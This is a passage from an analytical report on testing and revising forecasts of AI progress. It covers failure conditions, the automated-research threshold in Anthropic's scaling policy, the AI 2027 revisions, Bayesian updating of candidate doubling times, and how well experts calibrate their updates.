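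The forecaster could make each condition stricter. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to 5%. But the slow-side threshold would then drop from 40 hours to 26, and the chance of detecting an eight-month doubling time by June 2028 would fall from 80% to 57%.

It is better to keep the 5% rate and decide beforehand what one alarm means. A single alarm could start a review of the claim in that row, while the forecast as a whole would fail only after two. If the conditions are independent, the chance of two or more false alarms is 2.3%.

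### Checkpoints for customers who build their own software

Malo and colleagues have published conditions for a claim about the software market. They argue that AI agents could let companies build tools they would otherwise buy, and they split the argument into five links:

| Proposed link | Measure | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become more capable at software tasks | Time horizon, coding tests, cost per score | The doubling time lengthens |
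| People build more software | New code repositories and packages, code credited to AI | No change beyond the earlier trend |
| Alternatives to commercial products grow faster than software in general | Alternative repositories per 100,000 new ones | The rate stays flat |
| People use the alternatives | Installs, downloads, outside contributors | Use stays negligible |
| Buyers shift to building | Software investment, surveys, commercial installs | Shares and installs stay unchanged |

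Malo and colleagues also set dates for checking their forecast. By 2028, comparable surveys should show whether the share of in-house builders who are replacing paid vendors has risen above 18.6%. That baseline comes from a 2026 Stack Overflow survey, in which 13,338 people described the software they build in-house. By 2031, software vendors whose products customers could replace should show pressure on the number of users they sell to, their prices, their packaging or their revenue. The forecasters treat the near-total disappearance of paid application software by 2036 as an extreme hypothesis. If agents keep improving while direct measures of replacement stay flat through these checkpoints, they say, their warning is "wrong in its strong form".

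Separating the links is the best feature of this design, because more code could appear without anyone cancelling a subscription. The second link comes closest to a complete condition. The earlier trend supplies a threshold, and a regression tests whether growth changed after the first coding agents arrived in February 2025. On PyPI, a registry of Python software, new packages had been growing 1% a year and then grew 23%. But Malo and colleagues published the condition together with the data that satisfied it, so it did not test a prediction about the future.

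Most of the other links lack a threshold. For example, they estimate a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154, so a new estimate of 135 would be longer but still well within the interval. "Above 154 days" would have been a usable condition. They also needed a rule for what to do if the measure changed, because METR replaced its suite the following month.

The failure condition for the last link doesn't cover what has happened so far, because the shares of software investment have shifted away from building instead of staying unchanged. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The investment data are also a poor test, as Malo and colleagues point out, because they value in-house software by what firms pay developers, so the figure wouldn't change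 if the same staff built twice as much with AI.

The 2028 checkpoint has a measure, a baseline and a year, but no threshold for how large a rise would count. With two surveys of this size, a rise to about 19.4% would exceed normal sampling error. But Stack Overflow's respondents choose whether to take part, and a change in who answers could easily shift the result by more than that. A threshold of 25%, with the same question put to the same kinds of respondents, would be a much better test.

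The 2031 checkpoint is easier to satisfy because any one of four kinds of pressure seems to be enough. If each had an independent 20% chance of appearing for unrelated reasons, at least one would appear 59% of the time. Malo and colleagues propose comparing exposed vendors with less exposed ones, which would rule out some of these coincidences, but they don't list the vendors. They could have used the 12 commercial products they had chosen before searching for alternatives.

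### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets a threshold for automated AI research that calls for stronger safeguards once it is met. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which is the disputed condition.

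An acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

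The policy explains doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, together they improve ninefold. Two years of progress in one year would then be an 81-fold improvement, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

Anthropic had to clarify this threshold twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July the company addressed cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen from ten index points a year to five, but AI kept it at ten, the rate would be double what it would have been without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count. It admitted in the same update that the threshold "has proven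 difficult to operationalize".

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report used a small survey with loosely framed questions.

Anthropic said in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, again treated that threshold as not met. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in the card that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5.

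On 5 November, METR published its 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic's progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR read that work together with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then.

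*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. On 10 November, in a filing for its public share sale, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Both statements can be correct because the policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes.

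The word "expect" is sensible in a safety rule because, if stronger security takes months to build, a company should start before the dangerous capability arrives. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead Anthropic must look or how confident it must be, so the company could have justified the same verdict months earlier or later.

It also doesn't specify how to treat uncertainty. METR's interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two was narrowly missed if the central estimate has to reach it, missed by a wide margin if the whole interval has to be above it, and met if the interval only has to include it. The last reading makes the most sense for a safety rule, as long as missing a real acceleration is worse than preparing too early.

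The baseline can change the answer too. Suppose an index used to rise ten points a year and now rises 19, a speed-up of 1.9. If AI already contributed one of the original ten points, progress without AI was nine points a year and the speed-up is 2.1. Anthropic therefore has to decide when AI's contributions became significant, and the policy gives no date. Ord's lower estimate of 1.4 would leave the company well below the threshold.

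The judges named in the policy work for the company. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether each risk report is adequate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies that officer as co-founder Sam McCandlish. A full outside review is required only when Anthropic has judged a model to be over the threshold and the report on it is heavily redacted, although a separate trust that helps oversee the company can request one earlier. An outside judge is most useful before Anthropic decides that a model is over the threshold, when the company may be reluctant to make that decision.

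Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold even though it had an interest in not doing so. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November, nine days after the filing. But companies selling shares must by law disclose important risks, so the announcement is only limited evidence that internal judges are enough.

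### Gaming, single misses and unlisted breaks

Publishing a condition could encourage people to manipulate the measure. AI companies already have reasons to train models for well-known tests, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often saturate within two years and that test questions have leaked into training data. If training for tests or leaked questions raises scores without raising capability, it hides a slowdown, so the slow-side condition is most at risk. It would help to have a second measure, run by someone outside the AI companies, whose questions are secret or frequently replaced. A large gap between the two measures could then be a void condition.

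Forecasters can also game their own conditions by choosing thresholds they are almost certain to pass. If the slow-side threshold had been ten hours, even an eight-month doubling time would have triggered the failure condition only about 8% of the time. Readers can spot this if the forecaster publishes each condition's chance of a false alarm and its chance of detecting a stated change.

A failure condition can be useful even though a single miss can't refute a probabilistic forecast. An outcome with a 5% chance will sometimes occur. Popper recognised this problem with statements about probability, and thought scientists had to agree on when to treat a very unlikely result as ruled out. In the constructed example, a reading below 40 hours has a 5% chance if the trend holds and an 80% chance if the doubling time has lengthened to eight months, so it is 16 times as likely after the slowdown.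 Someone who considered only those two possibilities, and had given the slowdown a 20% chance, should give it 80% after such a reading.

The most serious objection is that forecasters may not think to list the important breaks. Dewar's method helps planners find hidden assumptions, but they can't know when they have found them all. Conditions on outcomes are therefore safer than conditions on causes. A reading below 40 hours counts against the forecast whether the cause is a war, a chip shortage or an unexpected limit in how models learn.

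Outcome conditions don't help if the change also removes the measurement. If companies kept their best models for internal use, METR's public series could stop tracking what AI can do, and the capability conditions could be void year after year. The forecaster can prepare for this by adding a rule that after two void results in a row, the claim is untested and they must either find another measure or stop citing the forecast.

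## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

A failure condition is either met or not, but a new data point that doesn't meet it still makes some slopes more likely and others less likely. A forecaster can track this by assigning probabilities to several candidate slopes and updating them with each new data point.

In this constructed example, the forecaster starts with three possible doubling times for the time horizon. Six months later the horizon has grown by 1.0 doubling, and the reading has a standard error of 0.5:

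| Doubling time | Prior probability | Predicted growth, in doublings | Likelihood of the reading | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 1.5 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 8 months | 25% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 36% |
| 3 months | 15% | 2.0 | 0.14 | 3% |

The likelihood is e^(−z²/2), where z is the gap, in standard errors, between the prediction and the reading. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.364, 0.221 and 0.020. Dividing these by their total, 0.605, gives the revised probabilities.

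The reading fell short of the 1.5 doublings predicted by a four-month doubling time, yet the probability of that slope stays at 60% because its likelihood almost equals the weighted average for all three slopes. Probability moves instead from the three-month slope to the eight-month one. This lowers expected growth over the following year from 2.8 doublings to 2.5, a change that anyone tracking only the most likely slope would miss.

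A second disappointing reading lowers the probability of the four-month slope much more than the first did. Suppose total growth after 12 months is 2.0 doublings, again with an independent error of 0.5. The four-month slope predicted 3.0, which is two standard errors too high. Its probability drops to 27%, and the probability of the eight-month slope rises to 73%.

The method can also mislead, because it compares only the slopes on the list. If the horizon had grown by four doublings in the first six months, the probability of the three-month slope would have risen to 96%, even though that slope predicted only two doublings, four standard errors too few. A forecaster should therefore reserve a few per cent of the probability for "none of these", and look for a new explanation when every listed slope has predicted badly.

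### The average revision should be zero

A forecaster who expects to be more pessimistic next month should be more pessimistic today. Suppose someone gives the four-month slope a 60% probability, and thinks a good reading would raise that to 70% and a bad one would lower it to 40%. The chance of a good reading must then be two in three for the possible revisions to average 60%. If the forecaster thinks good and bad readings are equally likely, the average is 55%, and at least one of the numbers is wrong.

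The rule is that the average revision should be zero. The common version, that the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable, is slightly too strong. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, so its average date is five years away. There is an 80% chance that the first year passes without the event, which moves the average date one year later. There is a 20% chance that the event happens that year, four years earlier than expected. The forecast will probably move later, but the average revision is still zero because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. The rule doesn't hold exactly for median dates, which AI forecasters usually publish, so a series of small delays doesn't prove that a forecaster made a mistake.

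Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For someone who updates correctly, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

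A forecast that starts at 60% has an uncertainty of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), so its movement, the sum of its squared changes, should average 0.24 over many such questions by the time they are settled. Someone who swings between 60% and 40% ten times has accumulated 0.40 of movement without becoming any more certain. If that happens on question after question, the forecaster is reacting to noise. Too little movement across many questions suggests that the forecaster is clinging to the starting view. Either pattern can appear by luck on one question, so a handful of quarterly revisions to one scenario aren't enough to tell whether its forecasters overreact.

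The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, told a reader that a year of new data should on average reduce the uncertainty in its forecast, but could easily increase it. If progress looked slow, the forecast would extend into years when computing power and staff numbers grow more slowly, so the possible dates would spread out.

### Four responses to a miss

Probabilities for rival slopes help only when the slope is the part in doubt. A forecaster who misses has four options:

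| Response | Evidence that calls for it |
|---|---|
| Keep the slope and widen the band | Readings miss on both sides of the line, or the measure proves noisier than the forecaster assumed |
| Re-estimate the slope | Several readings on an unchanged measure drift further to the same side |
| Change a linking assumption | The measure follows the line, but the predicted consequence comes late, early or not at all |
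| Abandon the scenario | Events contradict something the rest of the story depends on, and repairs predict nothing new that comes true |

Widening the band can make almost any forecast fit the readings, which makes it the most tempting revision. But a wider band is less informative for planners, and if the readings all miss on the same side, the forecast needs a different slope.

The best-known long-range AI forecast of 2020 needed new growth rates, but its structure was worth keeping. In that forecast, the "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the report's disputed premises held up, but that its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a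 similar revision to a successor model built by the researcher Tom Davidson. That model originally gave 2040, but computing power and algorithms improved faster than its inputs assumed. With updated inputs, the same structure gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A linking assumption can fail while the trend's slope stays the same. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the forecasters found no sign of it when they checked that August. The miss matters to the scenario's account of an arms race, but nobody could have predicted it from time horizons, and it is no reason to change the doubling time.

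Kokotajlo's test for abandoning the scenario is whether events are roughly on track or veering off in a different direction. Speeding the scenario up or slowing it down makes sense only if events are roughly on track.

Whichever response forecasters choose, they need to keep the old version available. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the forecast has changed, or by how much. For example, the chart of coding horizons published in *AI 2027* contained a drawing error. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that real progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind it. On the same data, the forecast was either about 50% too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which curve was used. If they had replaced the chart without saying so, readers would have seen only the more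 favorable comparison.

### Greenblatt's update on what didn't happen

A forecaster can learn from a development that fails to appear if it is clear what was expected. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that progress might become very fast that year as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), posted that August, he wrote that this might have meant 50% horizons of eight hours by then. GPT-5 had reached about 2.3 hours, which was 1.8 doublings short.

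He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but cut his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. The first revision implies that he considered the evidence about 1.9 times as likely if automation would not come by 2029 as if it would, which is a moderate response to one year's data. The smaller change for 2033 also makes sense, because horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, which was evidence against an early plateau.

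Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which proved too slow. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's January suite, the longest horizon would have reached about 18 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On METR's November suite, the longest horizons are around a working week. The difference between the suites probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

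Even so, the August revision was not a mistake, because the fast progress he had thought possible had not arrived and ignoring that would have been worse. He also mentioned in his post that the year's gains might be a single jump followed by slower progress, which was a sensible reading of the data until later models came out. If he had published a dated threshold in January 2025, his reasoning would have been easier to check, because readers could have seen, before he knew the result, how far he intended to move his forecast.

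### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has published more revisions than most forecasters, but it has also changed its milestones. It replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly less demanding milestone, the *automated coder*. The leading AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

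| Date | Forecast | New evidence | New definition or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario with full coding automation and superintelligence in 2027 | | |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the previous model | A smaller part of the change | New model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Three new models | New METR suite; Kokotajlo lowers the required horizon |
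| August 2026 | Automated coder: slightly sooner | Staff surveys, revenue | Two new ways to date the milestone; assumes no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | Several new extrapolations; a later milestone in the headline |

In the AI 2027 scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives earlier than in its writers' median forecasts. When they published it, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Treating 2027 as their central forecast exaggerates how much they later revised their forecasts.

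The new model of December 2025 started from METR's horizon trend and a guess about the horizon an automated coder would need. It then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which would delay the milestone, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward. For the stage after coding is automated, it modelled "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

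The forecasters chose later dates mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. They said that this and other modelling improvements changed their views more than the new data did, so the later dates were not a sign that AI had slowed down. Lifland's version gave late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

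One reader complained that moving the forecast date from 2027 to 2031 had somewhat reduced trust in the forecasters, and asked whether anyone could test the new model before 2031. The complaint is only partly fair, since correcting a known flaw is better than keeping a date for consistency. The request for earlier tests has more merit.

**February 2026.** Lifland and Kokotajlo ran some of those tests when they graded the 2025 predictions. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario's forecast and concluded that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months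 later than predicted.

If everything continued at 65% speed, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That calculation applies one factor to the whole scenario, but its parts had not kept the same pace relative to the forecast. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's "uplift", or how much it speeds up software research, was at only 17% of the prediction. The AI Futures Project replied to a similar point that the grade was arguably too harsh. A METR study had since shown that AI was helping programmers less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed, so much of the gap existed from the start.

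The choice of average also mattered. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred the lower figure of 65%, which is best read as a rough summary of a scenario that ran late in most places.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the reason was new evidence that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Other reasons did not involve new evidence of progress: METR's new suite gave a faster trend than the old one, and the forecasters had reanalysed existing data. They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

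Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This changed a linking assumption, and a simplified calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose the best 80% horizon is one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and growth is purely exponential. At 5.5 months per doubling, a three-year horizon is 69 months away. With both changes, the required horizon is one year, and it is 44 months away. The lower requirement accounts for between six and nine months of the 25-month difference, depending on which change is applied first. The actual model includes more factors, so its dates moved by less.

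In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reduced their reliance on time horizons. They had never agreed on the required horizon, or on whether the doubling time would keep shrinking as horizons grew. The AI Futures Project had argued that it must shrink, because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. A reader objected that an AI able to do ten-year tasks would already surpass what one person could do in a career, but its horizon would still be finite. Horizon data from shorter tasks can't settle that dispute.

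They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift instead. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the uplift is 2, and the gain over working without AI is 1. Kokotajlo assumed that this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Starting from an uplift of 2, the gain has to grow 19-fold, which takes 21 months and puts the milestone in May 2028. But he considered 1.04 a possible lower bound for today's uplift, and starting there delays the milestone until spring 2030. The threshold for an automated coder is clearer with uplift than with the time horizon, but today's value is much less certain.

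Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he supplied the parameter guesses for all three. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model too confident and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. His adjustment is the first response in the table.

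They also raised their estimate of how well reality was keeping up with *AI 2027* to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise may come from dropping older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, when SWE-bench Verified scores had fallen far short. They now stated that all their dates assumed AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. They had not made this clear before, so a reader can't compare the old and new dates without knowing what each forecaster had assumed.

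### The November revision

The largest revision of the year came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a 0.9 increase over the normal rate is about 0.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance of occurring by November.

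Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now considered 2027 likely if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

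They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend AI's uplift as staff report it | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

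The last method works like the opening example, but with thousands of slopes instead of three. The forecasters ran their model with many combinations of assumptions, discarded the runs that disagreed with the evidence, and used the rest. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast dates moved later, because that implied slower growth since then.

It also has the weakness of the opening example. If a model gave the outcome less than a 4% chance, the surviving runs are its most extreme ones. They may be right, or they may have matched the evidence for the wrong reasons, as the three-month slope did when growth was faster than every hypothesis predicted. The forecasters looked for the cause of the miss and reached no strong conclusion, so February 2027 deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations. Several of those extrapolations use Anthropic's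 data from the same months, so they are not independent of one another.

The revision depends heavily on the 1.7 figure being right. Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores gives a total speed-up of 1.4 instead of 1.9, and if AI caused 80% of that, it contributed about a 1.3-fold speed-up. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. If Ord is right, the evidence would hardly have been a surprise, and a revision of several years would be far too large. Naam's evidence that agents handle only short pieces of real research is another reason to be cautious about how soon they could replace researchers. A better revision would have spread probability across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and allowed for some chance that the 80% was wrong.

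thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also charged many of those who revised their dates with repairing an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. If forecasters could have guessed in August what METR would find, they should have moved in August.

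The August update offers some support for this. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that the gain from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues. But employees' opinions of their own speed are poor evidence, and an outside investigation with access to internal data was a good reason to give the same claim more weight. A well-calibrated forecaster should also see outcomes they gave a 4% chance happen about once in 25 forecasts. Of the four revisions since *AI 2027*, one moved the forecast later and three moved it earlier, and four is far too few to show that the direction was predictable.

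### Predictions for 2026

Short-range predictions give forecasters feedback sooner. In one published set of predictions, Epoch AI's index reaches 169 and METR's longest time horizon reaches 24 hours by the end of 2026.

In September, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, two points below the prediction with almost four months left. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, gaining two points takes about seven weeks, so the prediction looks close to right and may turn out slightly low. The time horizon has already exceeded its predicted value. A 40-hour working week is 0.7 doublings above 24 hours, or between two and three months of progress at METR's latest rate.

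By Naam's rule of thumb, 0.7 doublings correspond to between three and four index points, so a horizon that far ahead should have come with an index near 173. One explanation for the mismatch is that AI improved faster at long software tasks than at the index's broader mix of tasks. Another is that METR's new suite, which did not exist when the year began, gives longer horizons. Scoring older models on the new suite would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does, the horizon result is a reason to widen the band but only weak evidence for a new slope.

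### Experts who move too little

The AI Futures Project risks revising its forecast too much in response to a single report. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has found signs that its panel of experts revises too little. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

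Those dates alone don't show that the panel has ignored evidence, because its definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more than automating AI research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, another of the institute's 2026 reports, provides better evidence. It concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

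Updating too little produces repeated misses on the same side. In the opening example, the second disappointing reading should have cut the probability of the four-month slope from 60% to 27%. Someone who moves only halfway stops at about 44% and will probably have to move down again when the next reading comes. That makes the next revision predictable, which violates the zero-average rule.

Experts sometimes overestimate progress, though. In a 2025 survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Moving every forecast date earlier in response to both errors would have adjusted the benchmark forecast in the wrong direction.

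Conditional forecasts can expose an underreaction before it does harm. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters said how they would interpret hypothetical test results. One question asked how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. If such a result arrives, each participant's new forecast can be compared with their earlier answer. Anyone who said the result would change their mind, but whose forecast stays the same, has to explain what else they have learned.
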